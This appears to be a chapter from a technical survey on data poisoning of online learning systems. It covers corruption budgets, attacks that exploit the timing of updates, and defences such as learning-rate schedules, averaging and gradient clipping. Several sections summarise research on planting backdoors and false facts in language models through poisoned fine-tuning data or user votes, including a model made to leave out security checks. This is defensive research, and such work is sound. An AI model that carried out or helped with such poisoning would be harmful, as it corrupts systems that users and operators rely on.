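Even with a perfect comparison, the size of the damage depends on what the operator measures. The average-tracking learner shows this clearly. Suppose that it starts at the right value of 0, uses a constant learning rate of 0.01, and receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are corrupted and pull it towards 1. The corrupted inputs may come in a burst at the start, in a burst at the end, or singly, with one in the middle of each hundred. These figures follow from the update rule:

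| Measure of damage | Burst at the start | Burst at the end | Spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the final model | practically 0 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Error summed over the stream | 100 | 37 | 99 |
| Worst moment (largest error) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.016 |
| Clean inputs needed to bring the error below 0.05 | 253 | 253, all still to come | never above 0.05 |

The burst at the end raised the final model's error the most, and the burst at the start did not raise it at all. Summing the error over the whole stream reverses that order, because most of the late burst's harm would occur after the stream ends. Spreading the corruption out produced almost the same total error as the early burst, but the largest error was about one fortieth as large.

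Which measure to use depends on how the model causes harm. The final error matters if the operator is about to freeze the model and use it for a year. The summed error suits a recommendation feed where each poor suggestion does a little harm. For a chatbot, the worst moment may matter most. Tay's offensive posts ended its release within a day, and a good average over its other posts would not have prevented that.

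Recovery time depends on the event it is measured from. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update on Thursday 24 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Recovery took about five days from the first exposure, two from the diagnosis, or one from the start of the rollback. The O'Reilly guide reports that Google engineers who had practised rollbacks could contain a bad model release within the hour. Both companies recovered by replacing the model rather than waiting for clean data to repair it.

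#### Older skills

To measure the loss of older skills, an operator tests the model before and after an episode on tasks that it had already learned:

forgetting = accuracy before − accuracy after

Training on clean data can also cause forgetting, so corruption may not explain all of a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy on an old task falls from 80% to 62% after training on a corrupted stream, while a copy trained on the clean stream falls to 74%. Corruption then accounts for 12 of the 18 percentage points lost.

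This loss may not appear in any measure computed from the stream if the stream no longer contains the old task. A recovery time estimated from recent errors would then be far too short.

#### Harm to one group

An average can also hide severe harm to a small group. Suppose a spam filter handles a million messages a day with 99% accuracy, and 1,000 of them are newsletters from one small business. A competitor files false spam reports until accuracy on those newsletters falls from 99% to 9%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.09 percentage points, to 98.91%. Ordinary daily variation could easily hide that drop, and a 0.1-point improvement on all other mail would turn it into a small rise.

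Something similar can happen without an attack. The O'Reilly guide cites researchers at Jigsaw, a Google sister company, whose model for detecting abusive comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements containing certain identity terms, such as "I am a gay man". A test of average accuracy alone can miss this fault, since such statements may be a tiny part of the test data. The operator has to measure the affected group separately, so they must know in advance which groups to check.

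### Corruption budgets

Whether a defence works depends on how much corruption it has to withstand. Researchers state this as a corruption budget, which limits what an adversary can do and can also describe accidental faults. Three kinds of budget are common, and they allow quite different data streams.

The simplest budget is a number of inputs, K. If a spammer buys 500 email accounts and the operator counts at most one report from each, K is 500. Bursztein describes active black markets in accounts and internet addresses, so K depends partly on how much money the attacker has. Its effect depends on the length of the stream. Five hundred false reports are 5% of a stream of 10,000, but 0.005% of a stream of 10 million.

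The budget can instead be a share of the stream, ε, so that the number of corrupted inputs grows with the stream. If 5% of reports come from people who press "spam" to get rid of newsletters they signed up for, ε is 0.05, and waiting for more data does not dilute it. This budget suits steady contamination, but it doesn't ensure that the corruption is steady. With ε at 1%, an adversary may corrupt 10,000 of a million inputs, and all 10,000 may arrive together. At a learning rate of 0.01, that burst would move the average-tracking learner almost exactly to the adversary's value. Spread evenly, the same inputs would keep it about 1% of the way there. To rule out the burst, the budget has to limit the share within every short stretch of the stream.

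The remaining version limits the total size of the changes, C:

C = |change to input 1| + |change to input 2| + … + |change to input T|

Suppose a shop's model tracks a seller's average star rating, and a fraudster can add 40 stars in total. They could raise ten ratings from one star to five, or forty ratings from four stars to five. K is 10 in the first case and 40 in the second, but C is 40 in both. For the average-tracking learner with a constant rate, C equals the error summed over all steps when every change points the same way. The error at any moment can't exceed ηC, which is 0.4 stars at a learning rate of 0.01.

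The budgets differ most clearly when feedback is sincere but misleading. Suppose a model tracks an average score between 0 and 1, and every user's score is 0.05 too high because people like flattery. The learner settles 0.05 too high, as it would if 5% of the scores were a full point too high and the rest were accurate. But the flattery corrupts every input, while the large errors corrupt only 5% of them. A defence that assumes most inputs are accurate could deal with the large errors, but its assumption is false for the flattery, even though C is the same in both cases.

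## Attacks that use the order and timing of the stream

A corruption budget limits how much an attacker can change, but an attacker who poisons a stream also chooses when to make each change. They can test the deployed model, submit some false data, then test the model again and adjust. With a fixed dataset, the attacker has to finish before training starts, and the training software then shuffles the data.

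The average-tracking learner gives a rough estimate of how much timing helps an attacker. Suppose a competitor wants to keep a sender's spam score above 0.2, the level at which the filter flags the sender, while everyone else reports the mail as wanted. With η = 0.01, false reports that arrive at random must make up about 26% of all reports to keep the score there 98% of the time. A competitor who can see the score needs only about 20%, because they can file a false report whenever the score is about to drop below 0.2.

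### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the attacker in the way an engineer would describe a controller for a machine. At each step, the attacker sees the model's current weights and the next genuine input. The attacker replaces that input with another, the model updates on the replacement, and a new genuine input arrives. Each step costs the attacker

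λ × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker changed the input)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the model compared with the effort or risk of making changes. The first term can stand for several goals. The attacker may want to bring the weights close to a chosen target, push them away from a good model, or make the model respond in a particular way to a few special examples. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a cost k steps ahead count only γ^k as much as a cost now. The best attack is the rule for choosing replacements that gives the lowest expected total.

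In earlier work, Wang and Chaudhuri assumed that the attacker knew the whole future stream and could plan everything in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker that knows the update rule, the starting weights and every input so far, but not the future inputs or the probability distribution that generates them. It estimates that distribution from past inputs, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again after seeing the next input. Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that works even if the attacker doesn't know the update rule. They report that both methods came close to the best possible attack in their experiments.

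They also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the true probabilities. If δ measures the gap between the estimated and true probabilities, and g is the largest possible cost of one step, the extra cost is at most

γgδ/(1 − γ)²

When the stream draws its inputs at random from a finite set, the limit shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs the attacker has observed, so quadrupling the observations halves it. But the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, it equals 9,900gδ, while the total cost can never exceed 100g, so the limit is informative only when δ is below about 0.01. The experiments give better evidence than the theorem does that an attacker can do well early on.

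### How far a persistent attacker can move the model

Margiotta and colleagues took up the same control problem for an attacker who changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. They worked out where the model ends up if the attack never stops. Their setup has a "teacher", which is the function that gives the correct labels, and a "student", which is the model that learns online. The attacker has a target function and moves each label part of the way towards it:

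altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × target label

The label stays correct at a = 0, matches the attacker's target at a = 1, and overshoots the target above 1. The attacker tries to minimise the gap between the student's predictions and the target, plus a penalty proportional to Ca² for altering the labels. Here C sets how heavily label changes are penalised, whereas in the corruption budgets above it is the total size of the changes. A low C means a strong attack, because the attacker can alter labels with little penalty.

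The result is easiest to derive for a linear student that updates on very large batches. Let d be the student's distance from the correct function as a share of the distance to the target, so that d = 0 is a perfect model and d = 1 is the model the attacker wants. If the attacker holds a constant, the student eventually fits the average label and settles at d = a. Measured on a common scale, the attacker then pays ½Ca² for altering labels and ½(1 − a)² for the remaining gap. The sum is smallest when Ca = 1 − a, which gives

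d = 1/(C + 1)

The distance changes smoothly with C, but accuracy does not. Suppose the target is the exact opposite of the correct function, so that it labels spam as "not spam" and vice versa. The student's score for any input is then 1 − 2d times the correct score. As long as d is below 0.5, every score has the correct sign and accuracy is 100%. Once d passes 0.5, which happens when C falls below 1, every score has the wrong sign and accuracy is zero. At C = 1.1, the student still classifies everything correctly, but its scores have shrunk to about 5% of their correct size. An operator would therefore need to track the size of the scores, not just accuracy, to have any warning.

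#### Small batches and clean data

Many online learners update on a few inputs at a time, which helps the attacker. For batches of P inputs with normally distributed features, Margiotta and colleagues find that the average student settles at

d = 1/(CP/(P + 2) + 1)

if the attacker uses one value of a for the whole batch and chooses it by looking one step ahead. With a single input, the attacker can make large changes where they move the student most and small ones elsewhere. With a large batch, one value of a has to suit all the inputs, so the attacker can't exploit the differences between them. An attacker who can choose a separate value for every label gets the single-input result, 1/(C/3 + 1), at any batch size. Larger batches therefore protect the model only against attackers who can't tailor each label.

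Clean data that the attacker can't touch also reduces the distance. If the attacker can alter only a share ε of each batch, the distance becomes 1/(CP/(εP + 2) + 1). For large batches this is about 1/(C/ε + 1), as if each change cost 1/ε times as much. The formulas give these distances:

| | C = 3 | C = 1 | C = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large batches | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Batches of 10 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
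| One input at a time | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Very large batches, half of each clean | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Mixing in clean data reduces the offset but never removes it, as with steady contamination of the average-tracking learner. The formula assumes that the attacker ignores the clean data when deciding how far to alter the rest. It also allows labels to overshoot the target, which matters a lot when ε is small. To bring the student to the target by altering 10% of the labels, the attacker has to change each one by ten times the gap between the correct and target labels. If the system accepts only labels between the two, the student can settle at most a tenth of the way to the target. With that restriction, the linear student's accuracy can't collapse unless the attacker controls at least half the labels.

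#### Matching the learner's timescale

An attacker who looks only one step ahead has little apparent reason to alter a label, because one altered label moves the model very little. Margiotta and colleagues solve this by multiplying the value of the next step by D/η, the learner's memory length in updates, where D is the number of input features and η is the learning rate. In their main simulations, D was 10 and η was 0.2, so the attacker valued the next step as if its effect would last for 50 updates.

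Because of this adjustment, lowering the learning rate doesn't reduce the settled distance. A lower rate makes the effect of each altered label smaller, but the effect lasts proportionally longer, as in the average-tracking example, and the attacker raises the weight on the next step to match. The formulas for the settled distance therefore don't contain the learning rate.

With this weighting, the one-step attacker did almost as well as one who knew the entire future stream, and better than one who used the same value of a throughout. Zhang and colleagues found that a one-step attack performed poorly, but they tested a heuristic borrowed from research on choosing helpful training examples, and their attacker altered the inputs rather than the labels. The weighting probably explains much of the difference in results, since without it a one-step attacker ignores nearly all the lasting effect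 of each change.

#### Tests on images

Margiotta and colleagues repeated the attack on two image tasks: telling handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, and cats from dogs in the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For the digits, they updated every weight of a logistic regression model and of LeNet, a small neural network. For the photographs, they used two larger pretrained networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and updated only the last layer. In each test, the model first learned from clean data, and the attack then ran until the end of the stream.

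The distance depended on C much as in the linear theory, and smaller batches were more vulnerable. Accuracy collapsed once C fell below a critical value, but more gradually than the theory for very large batches suggests, because with small batches the weights fluctuate and the average accuracy falls over a range of C. The larger networks used weight decay, so they didn't match the correct function perfectly even without an attack, and they didn't reach the target under a strong one.

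The learners in these tests had no defences: they didn't check labels, limit the number of reports from one source or check themselves against a trusted set. The inputs came from an unchanging source, so there was no drift that could hide an attack or confuse the attacker. The attacker could see the model's state and, except in the calculation with clean data, alter any label in the stream. The results therefore show how much damage an undefended online learner could suffer from an attacker with far more control than a spammer with a few hundred accounts has.

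### Inputs that prepare a later collapse

A persistent attack on the labels eventually lowers accuracy, and an operator who notices can stop the updates. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, looked for a way to do most of the damage before anyone could react. Their attacker first feeds the model altered data that barely changes its accuracy. Then a single update on a "trigger" batch, which can be ordinary, correct data, makes its accuracy collapse.

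To a first approximation, an update on one batch reduces the loss on other data if the two gradients point in similar directions, and increases it if they point in opposite directions. In a normally trained classifier, gradients from two clean batches usually point in similar directions, so learning from one batch helps with the next. The preparatory data moves the weights to a point where the gradient on the trigger batch opposes the gradient on the test data. The attacker also keeps the test loss from rising by more than a set amount during this preparation, so an accuracy monitor does not detect it.

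In the paper's best-known result, accuracy on a ten-class CIFAR-10 task fell from 82.09% to 27.66% after one update. The model had trained on clean data for 20,000 updates and then on the preparatory data for another 1,000. Without that preparation, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Those figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates on their own data and a server combines them. The attacker there alters the updates directly, which gives much more control than altering images. In the simulation of online learning, where the attacker could only make small changes to the pixels, the largest drop Pang and colleagues recorded was about 12 percentage points. One of the techniques behind the largest drops raised the learner's momentum setting, which controls how strongly past updates carry over into new ones. Someone who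 supplies only data could not normally change that setting. Without that technique, the largest drop in the main comparison was from 81.16% to 70.13%. The same kind of poisoned batch without preparation caused a drop of less than 3 points.

The damage grew with the length of the preparation. In the federated simulation, accuracy after the trigger batch was as follows, for one setting of the attack:

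| Preparatory updates | Accuracy after a clean trigger | Accuracy after a poisoned trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 61.9% |
| 200 | 63.0% | 34.4% |
| 500 | 41.7% | 15.6% |

More clean training beforehand did not reliably help. With 100 passes through the clean data instead of 40, the same setting still left accuracy at about 25% after 1,000 preparatory updates, although a milder setting did much less harm than before. Strictly limiting the size of each update, known as gradient clipping, did help, but it also slowed ordinary learning. When Pang and colleagues lowered the limit from 10 to 0.1, accuracy after the trigger rose from 27.66% to 80.98%. An intermediate limit of 1 almost completely stopped the ordinary poisoned batch, but accuracy still fell to 69.54% after the prepared attack because that attack needs smaller updates.

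A budget stated as a share of all data understates this attack. Two passes of altered data after 40 clean ones make up only 4.76% of the total, but the attacker may control everything the model learns from during those two passes. In the online simulation, accuracy at the trigger fell by 12.0 points when the attacker altered every image, and still fell by 6.2 points when the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that the altered images are hard to notice because the attack spreads its effect over many states of the model, so no single image needs a conspicuous change.

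To do this, the attacker has to follow the weights as they change, hold data that resembles the operator's test set, and know well in advance which batch will serve as the trigger. Few outsiders could do that against a company's private model. If someone did, an operator who restored the version from just before the collapse would bring back the prepared weights, even though that version had passed its accuracy tests.

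### Damage to what the model has yet to learn

An attacker can also prepare a model over much longer periods when it learns a series of tasks. In Kluss and Bunzel's label exchange, for example, every 2 is labelled 9 before the real 9s arrive. They call the corrupted data a "learning blocker" because the harm appears in a stage of training that the attacker never touched. Tests at the end of the corrupted stage can't measure accuracy on a class that the model hasn't been trained on yet.

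Timing made a clear difference in one of Kluss and Bunzel's experiments, in which they replaced all the images of one digit with images of a later digit and kept the original label. Corruption in the first of ten stages did the most damage, reducing accuracy on the last digit by 60% when that digit was the target. The attack did much less damage when the two digits' stages were close together. Exchanging the labels instead produced no consistent pattern with the distance between stages. Kluss and Bunzel did not vary the order in which the network learned the digits, so some of the apparent effect of timing may come from which digits were early or late.

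Kluss and Bunzel also tried four subtler attacks, in which an attacker with a copy of the model makes small changes to images, on average to fewer than half of the 5,000 in a stage. When the attacker changed images in the target stage, accuracy on that stage fell almost to zero. Changing images in the stage before gave mixed results. One version left accuracy on the next stage about the same for one learning method and raised it in five of eight cases for another. The other version reduced accuracy on the next stage by up to 10% in some cases and raised it in others. Accuracy on the altered stage fell much more, by up to 70%. There is therefore good evidence for delayed damage when an attacker can mislabel an entire class, but only weak evidence when the attacker must make subtle changes.

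These subtler attacks need a copy of the model, and Hu and Duan likewise assume an attacker who knows the model's current state. In their analysis, an attacker who adds random noise does the most harm by concentrating it on the features to which the weights are most sensitive. But *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes an attack that corrupts a single task without any access to the trained model. According to the paper, most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad, an assumption that fails when an attacker controls one whole task.

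### False facts through user feedback

Chatbot users usually can't access the model's weights or write its training data directly, but they can choose what to ask and vote on the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether this is enough to plant a false claim. Their attacker gets the model to sometimes produce the false statement, then votes for it. The operator later trains the model on all users' votes.

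In the experiment, a language model with seven billion parameters was trained on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of which came from the attacker. One false claim was about an imaginary animal called a wag. The model chose this claim over the correct answer, that no such animal exists, in 5% of tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so an operator who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

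The most worrying result, from Hillel and colleagues, is that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not on their share of the total. In an experiment with false financial news, the attacker supplied 100 ratings and other users supplied 10,000. The model chose the false story in 73% of tests, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to push it back. For planted facts, a budget that counts corrupted inputs may therefore predict the damage better than one that measures their share.

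The results are much weaker when the model has to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings and up to 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. With only 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions, perhaps because it could already write the code both ways and the ratings only had to make it favour the less secure one. A different training method, DPO, also gave weaker results. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable, but they report 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers.

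Hillel and colleagues trained the model on a fixed set of ratings, as an operator would in a periodic update, rather than online. The order of the ratings played no part in the attack. The attacker still responds to the current model, because only that model's answers are available to vote on. If an operator repeats the process every few hours, the attacker can see which claims the model has learned and vote again, but the experiments did not test repeated rounds.

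Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested experimental language models of up to three billion parameters that learn from a stream of claims by selecting the most surprising ones. Lies that contradict what a model has already learned are surprising, and after training on the selected claims, a model asserted 99% to 100% of such lies. Selecting claims at random reduced this to about 89%. Holding back claims that strongly contradicted what the original model had learned also reduced the number of lies learned, but an attacker with access to the model could test lies on it first and submit only those that would pass.

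## What learning-rate control can and cannot limit

Lowering the learning rate costs almost nothing. The operator needs no stored data and no list of suspicious users, and changes a single number. The argument for a low rate, or for one that falls over time, has four premises:

1. An update moves the weights by η times the gradient, so a smaller η means a smaller move.
2. A burst contains a limited number of updates, so a smaller η also limits how far a burst can move the model.
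3. The model is already good when η becomes small, so it loses little by learning slowly from then on.
4. The corrupted inputs arrive after η has become small.

Premise 1 is simple arithmetic, but it protects the model only if gradients are bounded. With η at 0.001, a gradient of 1,000 moves the weights as far as a gradient of 1 does with η at 1. Premise 2 is true of the largest error but not of the error summed over time. It also doesn't cover steady contamination, which brings the average-tracking learner to the same estimate at any constant learning rate. Premise 3 fails when there is drift. Premise 4 may hold for a logging fault, but not necessarily for an attack, because an attacker can choose when to act.

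### The 2018 comparison of schedules

Wang and Chaudhuri compared three schedules under attack. They first fitted a logistic regression classifier offline to one set of examples, then updated it once on each of 400 others. They used four datasets: artificial points in two dimensions, handwritten 1s and 7s, small pictures of sandals and boots, and Spambase, a public collection of emails.

The learning rate was constant, fell as 1/√t, or fell as 1/t. On every dataset except Spambase, these rates were 0.005, 0.1/√t and 0.25/t. By the last example, the 1/√t rate had also reached 0.005, and the 1/t rate had fallen to about 0.0006. With clean data, the classifier was more than 90% accurate under all three schedules.

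The attacker, who knew the whole stream in advance, could replace a limited number of examples with any others whose features lay in the permitted range. In one version of the test, the attacker wanted the final model to be as bad as possible. In the other, the attacker wanted the most error over the whole run. One attack method repeatedly altered whichever example had the most influence, and another searched for the best unbroken run of examples to alter. These are the positions that the two methods mostly chose:

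| Schedule | To damage the final model | To damage the whole run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| 1/√t | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| 1/t | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

Another method altered a block of examples at the start and then others at regular intervals. Against the 1/t schedule, it worked best when three quarters of the changes were in the opening block. This method generally did the most damage over the whole run.

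All the attacks did more damage under the 1/t schedule than under the other two. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that the rate falls so quickly that every later model depends on a few early examples. They offer this as a conjecture, but the average-tracking learner supports it. Suppose that the learner starts at the correct value, uses the same learning rates for 400 inputs, and receives 20 corrupted inputs that pull it towards D. The update rule then gives these errors in the final model:

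| Schedule | First 20 inputs corrupted | Last 20 inputs corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, 0.005 | 0.014D | 0.095D |
| 0.1/√t | 0.024D | 0.097D |
| 0.25/t | 0.29D | 0.013D |
| 1/t | 0.05D | 0.05D |

The top three rows match the positions that Wang and Chaudhuri's attackers chose. They also show that the 0.25/t schedule is the most vulnerable, since the best-timed attack moves the final model about three times as far as under the other two. The first 20 of its 400 steps account for more than half the sum of its learning rates, and the later updates are too small to overwrite what the model learned in those steps.

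The bottom row shows that a 1/t schedule can be less fragile than this. At exactly 1/t, every input counts equally in the final model. An early burst would still produce a total error of about 79D over the 400 steps, compared with 17D at the constant rate. Ranking schedules by shape alone is therefore too simple, because the coefficient of 1/t also matters.

A small learning rate late in the stream protects against a late burst of corrupted inputs. In the table, the last 20 inputs move the final model about one-seventh as far under 0.25/t as at the constant rate. But the small rate does this by giving those inputs less weight and the early ones more. If the 20 corrupted inputs were scattered through the stream at random, the average error in the final model would be between 0.04D and 0.05D under all four schedules. The choice of schedule therefore matters little on average for accidental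 corruption that could happen at any time, but it matters a great deal when an attacker can choose when to corrupt the inputs.

The experiment's stream of four hundred examples is very short, and few real attackers would know all of it in advance. The results still suggest a precaution for streams of any length, which is to train the model on data checked by staff while the learning rate is high and on data from the public only once the rate is low.

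### Restarting the schedule after deployment

That precaution lasts until the operator needs the model to learn quickly again. A spam filter whose learning rate has fallen to 0.0001 will be slow to learn a new kind of spam, so the operator may reset the schedule to a higher rate and let it fall again. The model is then vulnerable again while the rate is high, but this time it is learning from live data.

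After 10,000 clean inputs on a 1/t schedule, a burst of 100 corrupted ones moves the average-tracking learner by only 0.0099D. If the operator resets the rate to 0.01 immediately before the burst and lets it fall as before, the same 100 inputs move it by 0.50D, about fifty times as far. The error then takes 199 clean inputs to halve.

An attacker who notices that the learning rate restarts at a fixed time, such as every Monday morning, can easily exploit the pattern. If a rise in errors triggers the restart, an attacker can cause one by sending false reports that raise the measured error, and the false reports that follow then count for much more. Wang and Chaudhuri didn't test restarts, so this is a deduction from the update rule, not an observed attack. Continuing to train a deployed model each day raises the same problem if every run begins with a high rate. An operator can reduce the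 risk by using checked data for the first part of each run.

### Tests on neural networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison on a neural network that updates on live data while an attacker responds. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists attacks on incrementally updated models as future work. Two sets of experiments on related systems support different conclusions.

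Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The fine-tuned models went through their training data once, which resembles online learning, although the data was fixed in advance.

In one test, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever it saw the trigger. With 1,000 training examples, the attack needed about 20 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time at the highest learning rate, and about 90 at a rate 16 times lower. The 16-fold cut raised the number needed only about 4.5-fold, whereas in the average-tracking learner it would rise roughly 16-fold. Ninety examples is also not many, and in a separate test at a fixed rate, between 50 and 90 were enough whether the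 training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

They also compared a constant learning rate with one that fell linearly, using Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, and a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The falling rate made the attack much less successful when the poisoned examples came at the end of the data, but made little difference when they were spread evenly throughout.

Poisoned examples at the beginning mostly failed under both schedules, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. The 2018 result appears to be the opposite, but the schedules were very different. A linearly decaying rate is still at half its starting value midway through the run, and the first twentieth of the steps accounts for only about 10% of the summed rate, compared with 55% for the 0.25/t schedule over 400 steps. Later clean examples therefore had far more power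 to overwrite the early poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also placed their poison by simple rules and didn't search for the best positions. They could not fully explain why, with only 20 poisoned examples, an attack at the beginning could succeed where one at the end failed.

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, give a reason to keep the learning rate high. In an earlier evaluation of A3FL, a strong backdoor attack, the honest devices' learning rate had dropped sharply just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame repeated the attack with that rate held at 0.02. The backdoor's success rate after the attack fell by about 42%, and the time that rate stayed above 50% shortened by up to 79%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%. The attack was therefore less durable against devices that kept learning quickly than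 the earlier evaluation had suggested.

Better settings for the honest devices cut the backdoor's lifespan by as much as 98.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. But the honest devices could use a high learning rate without giving the attackers one, because the attackers chose their own. A single online learner normally applies the same rate to good and bad inputs. The result therefore applies best to the period after a burst of bad inputs, when the inputs are clean again and a high rate speeds up the repair.

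### Steady contamination

A falling learning rate doesn't protect neural networks from steady contamination either, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026). The paper models a network trained on data with a fixed poisoned share. The poison's influence grows as a power of training time even late in training, when each update is small. The late phase also starts from weights that earlier poison has displaced.

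*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much an attacker could achieve in the long run against linear online learners. Each input has a fixed chance ε of being poisoned, and the attacker can see the model before choosing the poison. At every step, the classifier multiplies its weights by (1 − ση), where η is the learning rate and σ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights (regularisation). If the classifier doesn't get the current example right by a sufficient margin, it also adds ηz, where z is the example's features multiplied by its label and has a length of at most 1.

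A little algebra shows why the learning rate alone can't deal with this attacker. A poisoned example adds at most η to the size of the weights, and each later step shrinks that by a factor of 1 − ση. On average, all the past poison together contributes at most

ηε(1 + (1 − ση) + (1 − ση)² + …) = ε/σ

The learning rate cancels out of the limit. With 5% poison, the limit is 5 when σ is 0.01 and about 0.8 when σ is 0.06. The operator can lower it by increasing the penalty σ, but this also shrinks the weights that the classifier learns from honest examples.

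Bose and colleagues chose η and σ together. For each pair of values, they computed an upper limit on the damage using tasks similar to the real one. For a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, for example, they used other pairs of digits. They then attacked the learners by poisoning 1% to 5% of the data. The damage always stayed below the computed limit, and badly chosen settings left the learner much more vulnerable to attack. They also applied the method to a model that predicts how people will rate a chatbot's answers. That model learned only a linear rule on top of features from a fixed language model, and they leave deep networks for later work.

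### Two learners at different rates

An operator doesn't have to settle on one rate. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, ran two logistic regression classifiers on the same stream, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.0001. The system combined their predictions:

prediction = m × fast classifier + (1 − m) × slow classifier

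The mix m could vary between 0.08 and 0.92. After each update, the system measured the combined error on 200 clean examples that the attacker couldn't reach, and moved m a little in whichever direction reduced that error.

One test used handwritten digits, with 17% of the data poisoned during the attack. Before the attack, the weight on the fast classifier, m, was 0.92, so that classifier largely determined the predictions. When the attack began, m gradually fell to 0.08, and the slow classifier largely determined them instead. Once the fast classifier had recovered, m rose to 0.92 again. Suppose that during the attack the fast classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.1 and the slow one gives it 0.9. The combined probability is 0.16 when m is 0.92 and 0.84 when m is 0.08.

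This avoids much of the usual trade-off for a burst, because users get the slow classifier's resistance during the attack and the fast classifier's quick recovery afterwards. Under steady contamination, it mostly delays the degradation. If the slow classifier behaved like the average-tracking learner, it would move halfway to its contaminated value after about 6,900 updates, or about 220,000 examples at the experiment's 32 examples per update.

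The scheme depends heavily on the 200 clean examples. They include about 20 of each of the ten digits, so an attack on a small group of inputs might hardly change the measured error. Real drift is a worse problem because the fast classifier adapts first when the correct answers change. It then starts to do badly on the old examples, so m moves towards the slow classifier, which is now wrong. The operator therefore has to keep replacing the clean examples with newer, checked ones. Collinge and colleagues used the clean set in their experiment. They mention a rolling window of recent inputs from the stream as an alternative, but an attacker could poison that window too.

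### Averaging past models

Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no single version of the model depends heavily on a few inputs. Their example is to predict with the average of the weights from the second half of the run so far, while the learner keeps updating as usual. They leave open how well this resists attack.

If the average-tracking learner runs at a constant rate of 0.01 and receives 100 corrupted inputs after 10,000 clean ones, its own error reaches 0.63D. The average of about 5,000 past versions, nearly all of them good, has an error of only 0.007D when the burst ends, and that error peaks at about 0.019D some 400 inputs later.

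That peak is much smaller, but the bad versions stay in the average for about another 10,000 inputs. After roughly 350 clean inputs, the ordinary learner is more accurate than the average. Over the whole episode, the average's summed error is 139D, compared with 100D without averaging. Averaging also slows useful learning. If the data really changed after 10,000 inputs, the average would need about 3,500 more to absorb half of the change, compared with 69 for the ordinary learner.

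Averaging can't correct an error that all the versions share. If steady contamination holds every version at 0.05D, their average is also 0.05D. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result for a more general class of learners in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*. Even when they combined averaging with a filter for extreme inputs, their error bound still included a term proportional to the contaminated share, however long the stream.

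### Clipping large gradients

A low learning rate η limits how far a single update can move the weights only if the size of the gradient is also limited. Gradient clipping sets that limit. If a gradient is larger than a chosen value c, the learner shrinks it to size c and keeps its direction, so no single update can move the weights by more than ηc.

In the spam-score example, with η = 0.01 and a true score of 0, a burst of 100 false spam reports raises the sender's score to 0.63 without clipping. With clipping at c = 0.1, each false report adds only 0.001, so the score rises to 0.1. Clipping doesn't slow the recovery, because the gradients from clean reports are already within the limit. The summed error drops from 100 to about 15, which a lower constant learning rate could not achieve.

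Clipping can reduce the harm from steady contamination. If 5% of the reports are false, the unclipped score settles at 0.05. The clipped score settles at about 0.005, where frequent small decreases balance the rare clipped increases.

Clipping gives less weight to any input that is far from the current estimate, whether or not it is false. If 30% of the reports about a sender truthfully say "spam", the clipped score settles at 0.04 instead of 0.30, because the clipped learner follows the majority and has almost stopped tracking the average. It also adapts slowly to real changes. If a spammer takes over a sender's account and every report becomes "spam", the score takes 500 reports to reach 0.5, compared with 69 without clipping.

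Hu and Duan also note that a large update may come from a corrupted batch or from a clean batch that is correcting earlier corruption. Any rule that shrinks or rejects large updates can therefore block corrections as well as corruption. Strict clipping also slowed ordinary learning in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

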